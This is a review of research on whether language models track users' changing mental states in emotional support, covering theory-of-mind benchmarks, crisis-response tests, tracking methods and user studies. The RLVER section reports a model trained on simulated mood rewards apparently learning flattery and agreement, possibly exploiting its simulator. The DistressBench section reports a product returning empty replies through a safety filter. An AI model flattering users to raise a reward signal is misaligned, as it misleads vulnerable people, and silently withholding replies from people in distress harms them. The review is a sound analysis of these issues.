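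Models improved less on questions about change. On DynToM, whose characters' mental states shift over five scenes, Saxena and colleagues gave models a table with the correct belief, emotion, intention and action for every scene. If the models' only problem had been reading each scene, the table should have let them answer nearly every question. But Llama's overall score rose only from 19.7% to 22.0%, Qwen's from 35.7% to 42.2% and GPT-oss's from 13.0% to 14.5%. Giving Llama sample questions and answers from the same story worked better, but it still got only 26.8% of the questions about changes right, up from 15.9%.

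These small models may lack the ability to compare states over time. GPT-4o's trouble with changes between states it had named correctly supports this explanation, but Saxena and colleagues' scoring method leaves some doubt. They added up the log-probabilities a model gave to the words of each option and took the option with the highest total as its answer, rather than letting the model write one. This tends to favour short options, because every extra word lowers the total, and it may have affected DynToM's long answers more than SimpleToM's short ones. Saxena and colleagues also say that the remaining errors do not prove a limit on what the models can do.

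As a simple remedy, a support system could record the user's mental state after each message and show the list to the model before it replies. The SimpleToM results suggest that this would help the model act on the user's current state. But the DynToM results, if they hold, suggest that a list reading "afraid, afraid, calm" would not by itself lead a small model to work out what had calmed the user.

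### Choosing a supportive move

Deciding what to say to someone goes beyond predicting what Mary will do at the checkout. Liang and Nakamura (2026), in *Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue*, came closer to testing that decision with SocialMindChange. Its stories have five linked scenes, like DynToM's, but four characters, one of whom tries to support another while a competitive peer looks on. A model has to choose what the supportive character should say next, predict how everyone's mental states will then change, explain why, and pick the five-step plan that leads to a good outcome.

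GPT-4o did best, with 48.9% of the answers right, and five graduate students averaged 76.6%. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the comparison is history by now. The pattern within GPT-4o's score is more interesting:

| | Choosing the next message | Predicting, explaining and planning changes |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate students | 73–86% | 75–79% |
| GPT-4o | 62–77% | 33–41% |

In SocialMindChange, GPT-4o could choose a suitable message far more reliably than it could predict how the message would affect the people who heard it. Choosing was the hard part in DialToM, where every continuation is polite and sensible and only the seeker's mental state is supposed to distinguish them. In SocialMindChange, a model can rule out an unkind or tactless message without knowing much about the listener, and some wrong options break a stated condition, such as keeping the competitive peer involved.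 A model that knows how supportive people generally talk would therefore do well on SocialMindChange's choices and badly on DialToM's. In a real conversation, it might sound helpful until the user needed something unusual.

There is some evidence that GPT-4o relied on such general knowledge. Liang and Nakamura grouped each question about a change with questions about the mental states and the message it depended on. In 14–22% of the groups, GPT-4o got the change right after getting at least one of the others wrong. Its overall score also fell to 37.5% when they increased the number of characters from four to six.

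The correct answers in SocialMindChange come from a language model's plan for the story, so "what the message would do" means what the plan prescribed. *RESCUE-BENCH* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses 191 clips of real couple and family therapy, nearly 18 hours in all, instead of invented people. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled each clip, and three PhD-level annotators checked the labels against the video. Ten models had to recognise a person's emotion, infer how one person views another, and identify the pattern between them, such as one partner pursuing while the other withdraws. They also had to predict when the therapist should step in, whom to support and which strategy to use.

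The models did relatively well when they needed only an emotional cue from the current exchange, but struggled with people's views of each other, the patterns between them and choosing a strategy. So the gap between reading a feeling and deciding what to do about it also appears with real people in distress. Choosing a strategy is a harsh test, though, because it treats the therapist's choice as the right answer. One good therapist might reframe a quarrel where another would first ask the quieter partner to speak, so a model that disagreed with the recorded therapist did not necessarily choose badly.

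### What models leave out in a crisis

In a crisis, experts agree more closely on what a reply should contain. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages. For each conversation, a clinician revised a model-drafted list of about ten things a good reply should do, weighted by importance. More than half the conversations have several user messages, nearly always three. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers.

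Three language models judged whether each reply met each criterion. On 75 of the conversations, their joint verdicts agreed with individual clinicians slightly more closely than the clinicians did with one another. The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted criteria, and the median model met 71.4%. Replies that clinicians edited while looking at the criteria met 98.7%, so that figure shows only that the criteria can be met.

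| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Point to suitable help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Calm the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models did best at holding back and worse when they had to take a specific step. The very low figure for disclaimers matters least, because the instructions for drafting the criteria required a disclaimer in every conversation, whether or not a clinician would have thought to include one.

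Rein and colleagues then looked only at replies that met every criterion for recognising the crisis. In 35.3% of these (12,824 of 36,337), the model missed at least one step that the clinician wanted it to take to get the user to help. The rate ranged from 15.9% for the strongest model to 69.6% for the weakest. When the researchers examined 200 of the conversations with a missed step, 94.5% offered some route to human help and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. If the sample is typical, models offered no route at all in about 2% of the crises they recognised. In most of the other conversations with a missed step, the guidance was too general or left out something the clinician considered important. The claim that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources", which Nix (2026) made in TIME in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, is therefore too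 strong.

The scoring rule also makes the gap look somewhat larger. The judges counted only what was in the model's last reply, on the grounds that users get no help from something in an earlier reply that was later dropped. But in a chat, the earlier reply is still on the screen. In 21% of the sampled conversations with several user messages, the model had offered a way to get help earlier and left it out of its final reply. Someone who has just read a crisis line's number may not need it again, although someone in a panic may well overlook it.

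Longer replies tended to score higher on DistressBench. The leading model's typical reply had 747 words, compared with 320 for the median model, and it dropped to seventh place when the researchers adjusted for length. They note that the adjustment may be unfair, because naming a crisis line or making a safety plan takes words. But someone in acute distress may not read 747 words, and DistressBench doesn't measure whether they would.

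Rein and colleagues also tested whether the models could have done better. They showed 22 of the models one of their own replies that had missed a criterion, beside a reply that met it, and asked which was the better message to send. Then they revealed the criterion and asked which reply met it. They found that 85% of the lost marks came from criteria that models could apply when told about them, but that did not lead them to prefer the better-scoring reply. Another 4.1% came from criteria that models could not apply even when told.

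So the models mostly had the ability, as Llama did on SimpleToM, but the reason they didn't use it seems to be different. Llama's answers improved after a reminder, whereas the models in DistressBench explicitly argued, for 39.4% of the missed steps towards help, that leaving the step out was right. Pointing out the user's mental state may not change a model's reply if the model has a different view of what the user needs.

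Clinicians may not always be right in these disagreements, since urging a crisis line on someone who is sad but safe can do harm. Part of the preference came from the style of the clinicians' replies. When another model wrote the better-scoring reply, the models preferred it in 34.0% of comparisons, up from 10.4% when clinicians wrote it. Choosing between two finished replies also can't show why a model left something out when writing its own.

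Sometimes the model's reading of the user has no effect because the user gets no reply. One product in the study returned an empty message in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a safety filter. The rate was 34.2% in conversations where the user was becoming agitated, but only 0.8% in those about planning suicide.

Other evaluations support the general finding when users are openly in crisis. GeekWire reports that Mpathic, a start-up that tests models for AI companies, found that leading models often recognised distress but fell short of what a clinician would consider adequate. Mpathic sells help with this problem, so its result is weaker support than an independent one. Crises are only a small part of emotional support. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a test, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, that also covers everyday stress and difficult relationships,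 where there may be no crisis line to mention and the right next step is less obvious.

Models can still fail to recognise distress that a user doesn't state. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published an evaluation based on more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions of leading models. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and roleplay about suicide. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), most were also too willing to help with farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task". Reminding the model of its own estimate of the user's state would not help such a user, because the estimate would be wrong.

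## Ways of making a model keep track of the user

A small model made better predictions when it was reminded of what it had just inferred, so one remedy is to have a support model write down the user's state before every reply. Researchers have also had models weigh several guesses about the user, trained them on simulated users whose thoughts are recorded, and rewarded them when a simulated user felt better. Some have built separate models of a person's mind.

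An invented exchange helps compare some of these methods. A user writes that she missed her sister's wedding, that her sister has not spoken to her since, and that she feels like a terrible person. The model consoles her. A few messages later she writes, "I wrote her a letter last night. It's four pages." Something has changed, but she has not said what she now believes or wants.

### Writing the state down

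Kim and Kim (2026), in *A Mental State Extraction Dataset for Theory-of-Mind-based Reasoning*, introduced MENTOS, which labels each turn with the supporter's belief, emotion and intent, not the user's, and links them in a causal order. They trained a model to predict these labels, which then guide the reply. After the message about the letter, the model might predict that the supporter believes the user wants to make peace, feels encouraged for her and intends to ask about the letter. It would then ask what she wrote.

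A supporter's beliefs are often about the user, so such notes can amount to tracking the user. But the notes do not have to record what the user believes or when that changed. Kim and Kim report that the predicted states improved replies on ESConv and ExTES, another set of support dialogues. When they removed belief, emotion and intent one at a time, they found that each contributed something the others did not.

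An earlier system, described in *Enhancing Depression-Diagnosis-Oriented Chat with Psychological State Tracking* (Gu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), writes notes before each of the doctor's messages. The notes record the stage of the interview, information about the patient, a provisional diagnosis and the doctor's next step. The paper uses 1,339 Chinese conversations modelled on a clinical interview for depression. The stages follow the psychologist Albert Ellis's ABC model, in which an activating event leads to a belief and the belief to a consequence. For the user with the letter, the notes might read: "Stage: belief. Missed sister's wedding, feels guilty, has written to her. No sign of depression so far. Next: ask what she expects to happen." The reply would be a question about how she thinks her sister will react.

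Gu and colleagues measured how far the model's replies overlapped with the doctor's replies in the dataset, using a score based on shared words and pairs of words:

| Notes available before the reply | Overlap score |
|---|---|
| None | 30.9% |
| The model's own notes | 39.8% |
| The dataset's notes | 45.3% |
| The dataset's notes without the next step | 36.2% |

Adding notes on the patient and the stage of the interview raised the score by about 5 points. Adding the doctor's next step, one of eleven strategies, raised it by another 9, so more of the benefit came from planning the reply than from describing the patient. The dataset's note on the next step may also have hinted at the reply used for scoring.

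GPT-4 wrote most of the notes after seeing examples that people had labelled. When the researchers checked 200 of them, 163 (81.5%) were accurate, so the model learned from a fair number of inaccurate notes. In a separate test, human judges compared the note-writing model with ChatGPT in the role of doctor, while ChatGPT also played the patients. They thought the note-writing model was more like a doctor (54% to 34%) but worse at comforting (33% to 55%). These are old models, and a diagnostic interview has a more predictable order than most support conversations.

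A list of states does not show what changed them. *Dynamic Cognitive Planning for Cognitive-Functional Dialogue* (Liu, Yang and colleagues) has a model pair each state with the event that caused it. For the user with the letter, the record might be "missed the wedding: guilt, high" followed by "wrote the letter: relief, medium". If she became upset again, the model could look up what had helped. The whole system, which also plans several steps ahead, scored 77.8 out of 100 in automatic ratings, compared with 74.4 for the small model Qwen2.5-7B with an ordinary prompt.

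Written notes about the user can also go out of date. *Mind-Inference for Multi-Turn Emotional Support* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores the user's emotions, beliefs, intentions and desires separately from facts. When a new inference about the user's mental state makes an old one obsolete, the system deletes the old one but keeps the facts. For example, it might delete "thinks her sister is lost to her" and keep "missed the wedding". Without these deletions, the overlap between the system's replies and those of the human supporters in ESConv fell from 22.3 to 19.7.

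Overlap with one recorded reply is weak evidence of better support, since another supporter could be just as kind in different words. Also, if the old note is deleted and the user's despair returns, the model will have no record of how she got out of it last time. Marking the note as out of date, with the reason, would avoid this.

### Keeping several guesses

A single note commits the model to one reading of the letter. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue*, built a system, UKA, that keeps up to three guesses about what the user needs. At each turn it works as follows:

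1. The model writes its guesses in plain language. The user may want help deciding whether to send the letter, credit for having written it, or reassurance that her sister will forgive her.
2. For each guess, the model takes the part of a user with that need and calculates how probable her actual message would be. It converts these scores into probabilities.
3. It searches a memory of advice, in which each entry pairs a kind of situation with a strategy.
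4. It drafts up to four replies and simulates how the user would answer each of them under each guess.
5. It sends the reply that best combines support from the stored advice with different simulated answers under different guesses.

UKA would tend to choose "Are you thinking of sending it?" over "That must have taken courage", because the user's answer to the question would be different under each guess about what they need. The remark about courage would probably get a thank-you whatever they need.

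The system measures disagreement among the simulated answers by turning them into vectors and calculating how far they point away from their average. When helping users, it adds this disagreement to the support score. While it is still building its memory, it instead subtracts the support score from the disagreement, which favours informative replies that the stored advice does not yet cover. It then saves what it learned from the user's reaction, and the model's parameters never change.

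UKA resembles a Bayesian filter, but it calculates its probabilities from the latest message, with earlier messages as context, instead of updating its previous estimate. Its formula also averages the evidence over the message's tokens, so the evidence shifts the probabilities much less than it would under Bayes' rule. For example, if two guesses start at even odds and a ten-token message is three times as likely under one as under the other, Bayes' rule gives the better guess a probability of 75%, while UKA's formula gives it about 53%.

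Xu and colleagues tested UKA on Sentient Eval, in which a language model plays the user and reports a mood from 0 to 100. With Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the average final mood rose from 63.4 with an ordinary prompt to 82.9 with UKA. Most of the gain came from the stored advice, and removing it lowered the score to 70.5. Removing everything that modelled the user lowered the score only to 79.2, although the loss was twice as large for simulated users with a negative outlook.

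Choosing replies by how well they separate the guesses seems to have added very little. When the researchers instead used a simpler measure, the probability the model gave to its own reply, the score was 82.5.

The tests also involve little change in the user. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks usually give the simulated user a fairly fixed personality or hidden goal. Their results show that a model can get better at finding out what someone needs, but not that it would notice if those needs changed.

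### Training on users whose thoughts are on record

A model could also learn from a teacher that has access to the user's mental state. *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) creates such a teacher by simulating the user. At each turn, a language model updates a written record of the user's state, including lasting values and background as well as passing moods and concerns, and then writes the user's message from that record. A second role, called the Oracle, reads the same record and writes the supporter's reply. The researchers then train a smaller "student" model to produce the Oracle's replies from the visible conversation alone.

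Suppose the record for the user with the letter contains "does not intend to send it; afraid her sister will show it to their parents". The Oracle might reply, "It may have been worth writing even if nobody else ever reads it." The student learns to give this reply without seeing the record, and it stores no explicit estimate of the user's state in later conversations.

The student can learn to recognise any hints in the conversation that she will not send the letter. Without such hints, the student can at best learn the mixture of replies that suits all the simulated users who might have written the same words. It might then tell a real user who was about to post her letter that nobody has to read it. The Oracle may also give the student too few examples of asking what the user means, because it never needs to ask.

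The training set had 8,244 examples, of which 3,312 were replies in a dialogue and the rest were questions about the user with their answers. Wang and colleagues trained three small open models and tested them on how well they followed a user's preferences and how well they reasoned about characters in stories:

| Change after training, in percentage points | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
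|---|---|---|---|
| Writing replies that follow the user's preferences | +33.4 | +40.9 | +26.6 |
| Inferring a character's belief | +13.0 | +24.8 | −8.2 |
| Predicting a character's action | +7.5 | +17.8 | −7.0 |

OLMo became much better at giving users what they prefer but worse at working out what a person believes, so someone who tested only its replies would have concluded that it understood people better. In the two belief and action tests, a story counts as correct only if the model is right both when the character saw an important event and when they missed it. A model can learn to follow a stated preference without learning to tell these cases apart.

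Another comparison tested the two kinds of training data separately on Llama. Training on dialogue alone raised the model's score for writing replies that follow users' preferences from 24.5% to 66.0%, but barely changed its score on a multiple-choice test about users. Training on questions alone greatly improved the multiple-choice score but made the replies slightly worse. At least in this small model, learning to answer questions about users was not enough to improve the replies.

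The main comparisons are between models before and after training, so they do not show how much the Oracle's access to the user's thoughts mattered. Training on several thousand good replies from a teacher without that access might have produced some of the same gain. The tests measured personalisation and reasoning about stories, and only about a fifth of the simulated conversations the researchers analysed were about emotionally difficult situations.

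### Rewarding a better mood

In reinforcement learning, a model tries different replies and becomes more likely to give those that earn a reward. If the reward is an improvement in the user's mood, nobody has to write example replies or label what the user believes. But the training needs thousands of conversations, each with a mood score, so researchers have used simulated users.

*Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced the simulator behind Sentient Eval. Each simulated user has a personality, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting someone to listen without offering solutions. A language model writes rules in advance for how the user will react to different kinds of reply. After each message from the supporter, the simulator works through a series of questions about how the user would feel, updates the mood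 score, and writes the user's private thoughts and reply.

As a check, four people read 100 points in these conversations and judged whether the user's mood should rise or fall. They agreed with the simulator 85.3% of the time on average, and with one another 78.5% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the direction of the changes is plausible to an onlooker. A reported correlation of 0.82 with a standard questionnaire about relationships is much weaker evidence, because no person filled in the questionnaire. DeepSeek-V3 rated the simulated users' thoughts, and it had also written those thoughts and set the mood scores.

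Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, turned this test into a training method. They had Qwen2.5-7B talk to simulated users in 500 scenarios and rewarded it according to the user's mood at the end of each conversation. Its score on the test rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82.4, though Gemini is a far larger model. Conversations that ended with the user's mood near zero fell from 76% to 9%. The model's scores in mathematics and coding hardly changed.

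The best version wrote out its thoughts before each reply. Without that step, the same training reached only 61.7. Thinking first may help a model work out what the user needs, but also what will please them. The reward depends on the user's mood, not on whether the model read the user correctly, so it can't be used to tell which of these the model has learned.

The model seems to have learned partly to please the user. Its training instructions told it to improve its "friend's" mood or to bring the two of them closer. As training went on, it used more praise and more "deep empathy", a category that includes personal disclosures that agree with the user's view. Advice stayed rare. The user with the letter might feel best if the model told her that her sister was being unreasonable, but this could make a reconciliation less likely. Flattery would not always work on the simulated users, because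 some of them want help thinking a problem through.

Wang and colleagues at Tencent argue that the model did not exploit the reward just by writing more, because its output grew longer only after its mood scores were already high. This doesn't rule out flattery, which can be brief. DeepSeek-V3 also played the users in both training and testing, so the model may have learned what raises that simulator's mood scores. When the researchers made the simulated users more reserved and harder to satisfy, the trained model's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6, though some drop is natural on a harder test. A model trained on the difficult users from the start scored only 44.7 on that same test.

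UKA provides a better check, because Xu and colleagues replaced the simulator with an unrelated model. They compared UKA with versions of two other methods: PRINCIPLES, which reuses strategies from simulated practice, and MetaMind, in which several specialised agents propose and criticise guesses about the user. All of them used the open model Seed-1.6-36B:

| Method | DeepSeek-V3 plays the user | Claude Opus 4.6 plays the user |
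|---|---|---|
| UKA | 73.0 | 55.9 |
| MetaMind | 70.2 | 49.0 |
| PRINCIPLES | 67.9 | 54.4 |
| Ordinary prompt | 59.2 | 50.2 |

UKA still did best, but its lead over an ordinary prompt shrank from 13.8 points to 5.7. MetaMind's lead disappeared, even though it had not stored any advice from practice with DeepSeek-V3. So part of the mood score seems to depend on which model plays the user.

Human judges add to the doubt. They compared 40 pairs of conversations in each of four settings without knowing which method had produced them. In three settings, they preferred UKA to the ordinary prompt in 58–80% of pairs. In the fourth, Sentient Eval with Seed-1.6-36B, they preferred UKA in only 45%, which is too close to an even split to show a preference for either method. UKA had led by 13.8 points in that setting on DeepSeek-V3's mood score.

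### A separate model of the person's mind

The methods so far mostly let a language model decide how one state leads to the next. The Mental World Model, published in October 2026, calculates some of this with fixed formulas. According to *Beyond Large Language Models*, it takes a series of events and generates up to three ways the person might interpret the latest one. For the letter, these might be "I have finally apologised", "I have made a fool of myself" and "now it is up to her". It then scores each interpretation on 40 mental factors and predicts what the person will do, giving more weight to those that seem more likely.

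Earlier interpretations make similar ones more likely, and earlier moods carry over into the estimate of the current one. An event's influence fades over 3 to 60 days, depending on its importance, and past moods make up at most half of the current estimate. This cap limits how much an outdated reading can distort the result, but a fixed formula may still suit some people badly, because people differ widely in how long they stay angry about similar things.

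The specialised system scored 96.48% on its 1,420 DynToM questions. The best ordinary model in the comparison, Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash, scored 84.35%, far above GPT-4o's 64.0% on the full test. On questions about why a mental state had changed, the specialised system scored 97.50% and Gemini scored 43.75%.

These percentages are consistent with 320 "why" questions, 16 for each of the 20 stories. If that count is right, the system answered 172 more of them correctly than Gemini did, which accounts for its entire lead. Both scored about 96% on the other 1,100 questions. Gemini, an ordinary model that is not among the strongest of 2026, therefore matches the specialised system on nearly everything else in DynToM.

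The remaining gap is hard to interpret because some of DynToM's "why" questions have more than one defensible answer. A system that scores 97.50% on such questions may be better at identifying causes, or it may happen to break events down the way DynToM's stories were planned. The system also relies on a language model to produce the interpretations and scores, and *Beyond Large Language Models* does not name that model. Without the model's score on its own, nobody can calculate how much the added structure contributed.

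Another of its experiments, closer to what a supporter needs, used pairs of stories that differ in one important early detail and then continue with identical events. The specialised system predicted different reactions for the two characters to the end, as human annotators did. Gemini distinguished them less strongly, and three other models gradually came to treat both characters alike. Losing that distinction would be a serious fault in a supporter, who has to remember why the same remark from a sister hurts one user and not another. However, the system only predicts thoughts and actions, so a support product would still need another component to choose the reply.

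### Who decides what the user really felt

Nearly all these methods need a "true" mental state to learn from or to score against, and a language model usually writes it. In a simulation, the state comes first and the message follows from it. For instance, *ToMATO* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues) has role-playing models state their thoughts while they talk, and uses those thoughts as the answers to test questions. These labels are correct by definition, but they describe invented people. Gu and colleagues started from existing conversations, so GPT-4 had to guess the state and was sometimes wrong.

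Simulated users may also be too easy to read. Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can You Share Your Story?* that existing tests of model therapists use simulated clients who reveal their inner states clearly, which makes it hard to tell whether a therapist could uncover something unexpressed. The same problem affects training, because a model that practises on users who state their fears will get little practice with the user who mentions a four-page letter and stops there.

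Human review does not fully solve this problem. In Mind2Dialogue, annotators approved 98% of a sample of 1,240 conversations for coherence and consistency with the recorded state. They could confirm that a message plausibly came from that state, but many other states might have led a real person to write the same words. Kim, Yoo and colleagues therefore built a test that accounts for how open clients are and how well they understand their own minds. A woman who has put a letter to her sister in a drawer may not know whether she wants to send it, while a simulated user's record normally includes the answer.

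## Whether better tracking leaves people better helped

If the argument for tracking is right, a model that gets better at reading people should also get better at supporting them. Gong and colleagues tested this in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* They applied techniques meant to raise theory-of-mind scores to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, both now old models, and compared the support that the altered and unaltered versions gave.

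### Four techniques and a hundred people

Two of the techniques are prompts. "Foresee and reflect" tells the model to work out what the user needs, including unstated needs, and to answer the questions they are likely to ask next. "Perspective-taking" tells it to estimate what the user knows, wants and may have misunderstood before it answers. The other two techniques retrain the model on short stories similar to those in false-belief tests. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on correct answers, while reinforcement learning rewards it for producing them. The researchers could not use reinforcement learning on GPT-4o.

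They scored the versions on 300 support dialogues from ESConv, averaging seven qualities such as empathy, clarity and safety:

| Version | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 7.36 | 7.45 |
| Foresee and reflect | 7.54 | 7.50 |
| Perspective-taking | 7.42 | 7.53 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.47 | 7.39 |
| Reinforcement learning | not tested | 7.39 |

All three gains for GPT-4o were small but statistically significant. Llama gained from perspective-taking but got slightly worse after either kind of retraining, with losses on both safety and ethics. Reinforcement learning hurt it most, lowering its ethics score from 5.92 to 5.52, although its scores for listening and empathy rose a little. The same version had improved from 61% to 81% on a theory-of-mind test, so a model can get much better at answering questions about stories while giving slightly worse support. The support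 scores may also be a poor measure of quality, since unaltered Llama beat unaltered GPT-4o, a much more capable model.

A hundred people then tried the versions, fifty for each model. Each person picked a topic close to their own experience, such as a breakup, a job crisis or trouble sleeping, and had a three-round conversation. In each round they ranked anonymous replies, one from each version.

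Gong and colleagues measured agreement between these rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). W was 0.015 for the GPT-4o versions and 0.004 for the Llama versions. Fifty people ranking at random would produce about 0.02 on average. The p-values, 0.52 and 0.94, are the chances of seeing at least this much agreement if no version were better than another.

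The improvements may have been too small to notice. With fifty people per model, the study had a good chance of detecting a version that people ranked above each of its rivals about two-thirds of the time. It could easily have missed one that they preferred 55% of the time, and a gain of 0.18 points might produce no more than that. W can also be low when individuals have strong preferences, if they disagree about what is best. Some participants wanted sympathy before advice, and others wanted a short to-do list.

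Three rounds were probably also too few, but how the rounds worked matters more. After each round, every version continued from the reply that the participant had ranked first. No participant had a whole conversation with one version, so a version that tracked the user better had little chance to build on that in later rounds.

The study provides little evidence that tracking matters less than its advocates suppose, because the techniques barely affected tracking. On one theory-of-mind test, GPT-4o improved from 49% to at most 52%, and on another, perspective-taking made both models slightly worse. Neither prompt includes a question about what has changed since the user's last message. Some of the participants' complaints were about tracking failures, such as being given advice they had already tried and models that "just jump into solutions".

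### Following a simulated user's mood

Longer conversations give a model more chances to notice a change, and simulated users make them practical to run. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ESC-Eval*, trained a model to act more like a confused person than GPT-4 does and used it to test 14 models as supporters. Tan, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories*, ran conversations for 40 turns and introduced setbacks partway through.

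Their test, ETrajEval, has 328 distressing situations and 1,152 events that could make them worse. The experiments used 118 of the situations, with up to three events in each, and GPT-4o played the user. In one situation, an overworked project manager gets a harsh email at the 21st turn from a colleague who blames them for a delay. Only the simulated user learns of the email, so the model being tested has to infer from the user's messages that something has happened. That model also has instructions to use a particular technique, such as helping the user see the situation differently.

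Another model scores the emotion in each of the user's messages from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Tan and colleagues treat these scores as a first-order Markov process, which means that the chance of each next emotion depends only on the present one:

P(next emotion | all earlier emotions) = P(next emotion | present emotion)

This makes the path easy to summarise but omits the reasons for it. A user who is calm because of good news and one who is calm because they have given up would have the same prospects. Three measures then describe the path:

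- *Baseline Emotional Level* is the average score over the conversation.
- *Emotional Trajectory Volatility* adds up the rises and falls, multiplying each by 1 minus the score before it, and divides by the number of turns. Despite the name, higher is better.
- *Emotional Centroid Position* pairs the average score before each turn with the average score after it.

The second measure gives extra credit for lifting someone out of a low mood. Before the division, a rise from 0.2 to 0.6 adds 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. But a fall back to 0.2 subtracts only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so a complete relapse still leaves a net gain of 0.16. A model whose user's mood keeps swinging can therefore outscore one whose user's mood stays level, even though Tan and colleagues wanted to reward stability. The third measure adds little information because nearly every score appears in both averages. The gap between them is just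 the change from the first score to the last, divided by the number of turns.

The causal adjustment is meant to remove the influence of lasting traits such as personality, which can make one mood resemble the next whatever the supporter does. The software replaces the user's observed previous emotion with eight possible ones drawn from a bell curve, judges the current message in light of each, and averages the results. The curve starts on the negative side and is assumed to drift towards neutral as the conversation goes on, regardless of what happens to the user. The adjustment made little difference to accuracy. The scoring model got 751 of 836 human-labelled English dialogues right with it and 749 without it.

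On average emotion in English, the open model Kimi-K2 scored highest with 49.0 out of 100, followed by ChatGPT-4o (48.9) and DeepSeek-R1 (47.6). Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model came last with 33.9. In Chinese, DeepSeek-R1 led with 45.3. Kimi-K2 came first on the volatility measure in both languages. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and some of the results are odd even for that generation. The small Qwen3-8B beat OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and ChatGPT-4o may have benefited because GPT-4o, a closely related model, played the distressed user. The rankings show which models tend to improve this simulated user's mood, and nobody has checked them against what happens to real users.

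GPT-4o may also be easier to cheer up than many people. For *When Seekers Are Hard to Help*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked eight experienced counsellors to play difficult clients in chats with Chinese support systems. The counsellors gave one-word answers, rejected help, held back important facts or insisted on the bleakest interpretation. The researchers then built a simulated user that behaves this way and used it to test 17 systems. Another language model scored the conversations out of five.

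Nearly every system did much worse than with a cooperative simulated user. The best system, GPT-5.4, fell from about 4.9 to 1.8 for keeping the user engaged and from 4.9 to 1.5 for improving their mood. GPT-4o scored 1.2 and 1.1. Models built for emotional support scored 1.1 or less on both measures, although Zhao and colleagues found in 2024 that such models did better than general ones.

Much of this drop comes from the simulation. The simulated user is instructed to be disengaged, and on each turn the software has a 30% chance of making the user's emotion worse, whatever the supporter has written. No counsellor took the supporter's role in this part of the study, so nobody knows what score a skilled person would get.

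The differences between systems are more informative, and one pair of conversations suggests that following the user's changing state accounts for some of them. When the user rejected an exploratory question and asked for practical help, GPT-5.4 acknowledged the mismatch and gave practical help. When the user later objected that the suggested wording would never persuade their mother, it switched from trying to persuade her to setting limits. EmoLLM, a specialised model, kept recommending patience and communication after the user had called such advice impractical.

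### Two weeks with a companion

*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports a 14-day study of PAIR, a companion that runs mainly on Claude Opus 4.8. Of the 24 people who joined, 19 finished, all aged 18 to 33 and none in psychological treatment. They talked to PAIR every morning and evening and whenever something happened, in 1,093 sessions, or about four a day each.

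In each session, the participant described an event and rated how pleasant, how keyed up (rather than calm) and how in control they felt, on scales from 1 to 9. PAIR estimated the same ratings, and participants did not see its estimates before rating themselves. It then chose a strategy, such as changing the situation or looking at it differently, and talked the participant through it in about ten turns. Afterwards the participant gave new ratings and PAIR made new estimates. Each evening PAIR saved a note of up to 150 words on recurring worries, corrections and what had helped.

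These paired ratings make the study an unusually direct test of tracking. The last column below follows from PAIR's average errors before and after the conversation:

| | Correlation with people's ratings, before | Correlation, after | Average change people reported | Average change PAIR inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 0.67 | 0.61 | +0.53 | +0.18 |
| Control | 0.54 | 0.50 | +0.47 | +0.14 |
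| Activation | 0.24 | 0.18 | +0.33 | −0.63 |

PAIR estimated fairly well how pleasant people felt at a given moment, but it underestimated how much better they felt after talking with it. It also inferred that they had calmed down, when on average they had become slightly more activated. In DynToM, GPT-4o was similarly weak at tracking changes in mental states.

People felt better after the sessions. Those who began a session in an unpleasant state (4 or below) improved by 1.34 points on average, while those who began in a pleasant one (7 or above) fell by 0.11. However, people who report feeling unusually bad or unusually good tend to return towards normal anyway. Like ESConv, the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from PAIR.

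Participants' ratings of how well PAIR understood them were almost uncorrelated with the size of its errors (correlations between −0.01 and 0.10). Nearly all the ratings were 5 or more out of 7, which leaves little variation to explain, but the interviews support the finding. Participants said they felt understood because PAIR asked questions and acknowledged their feelings before it gave advice.

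One result suggests that misreading people matters. Participants could write a correction when they felt poorly understood, and 12 of them had some sessions with corrections and some without. Their pleasantness ratings fell by 0.27 in the sessions with corrections and rose by 0.56 in the others. But the causation may be reversed, since people who are feeling worse may be quicker to find fault.

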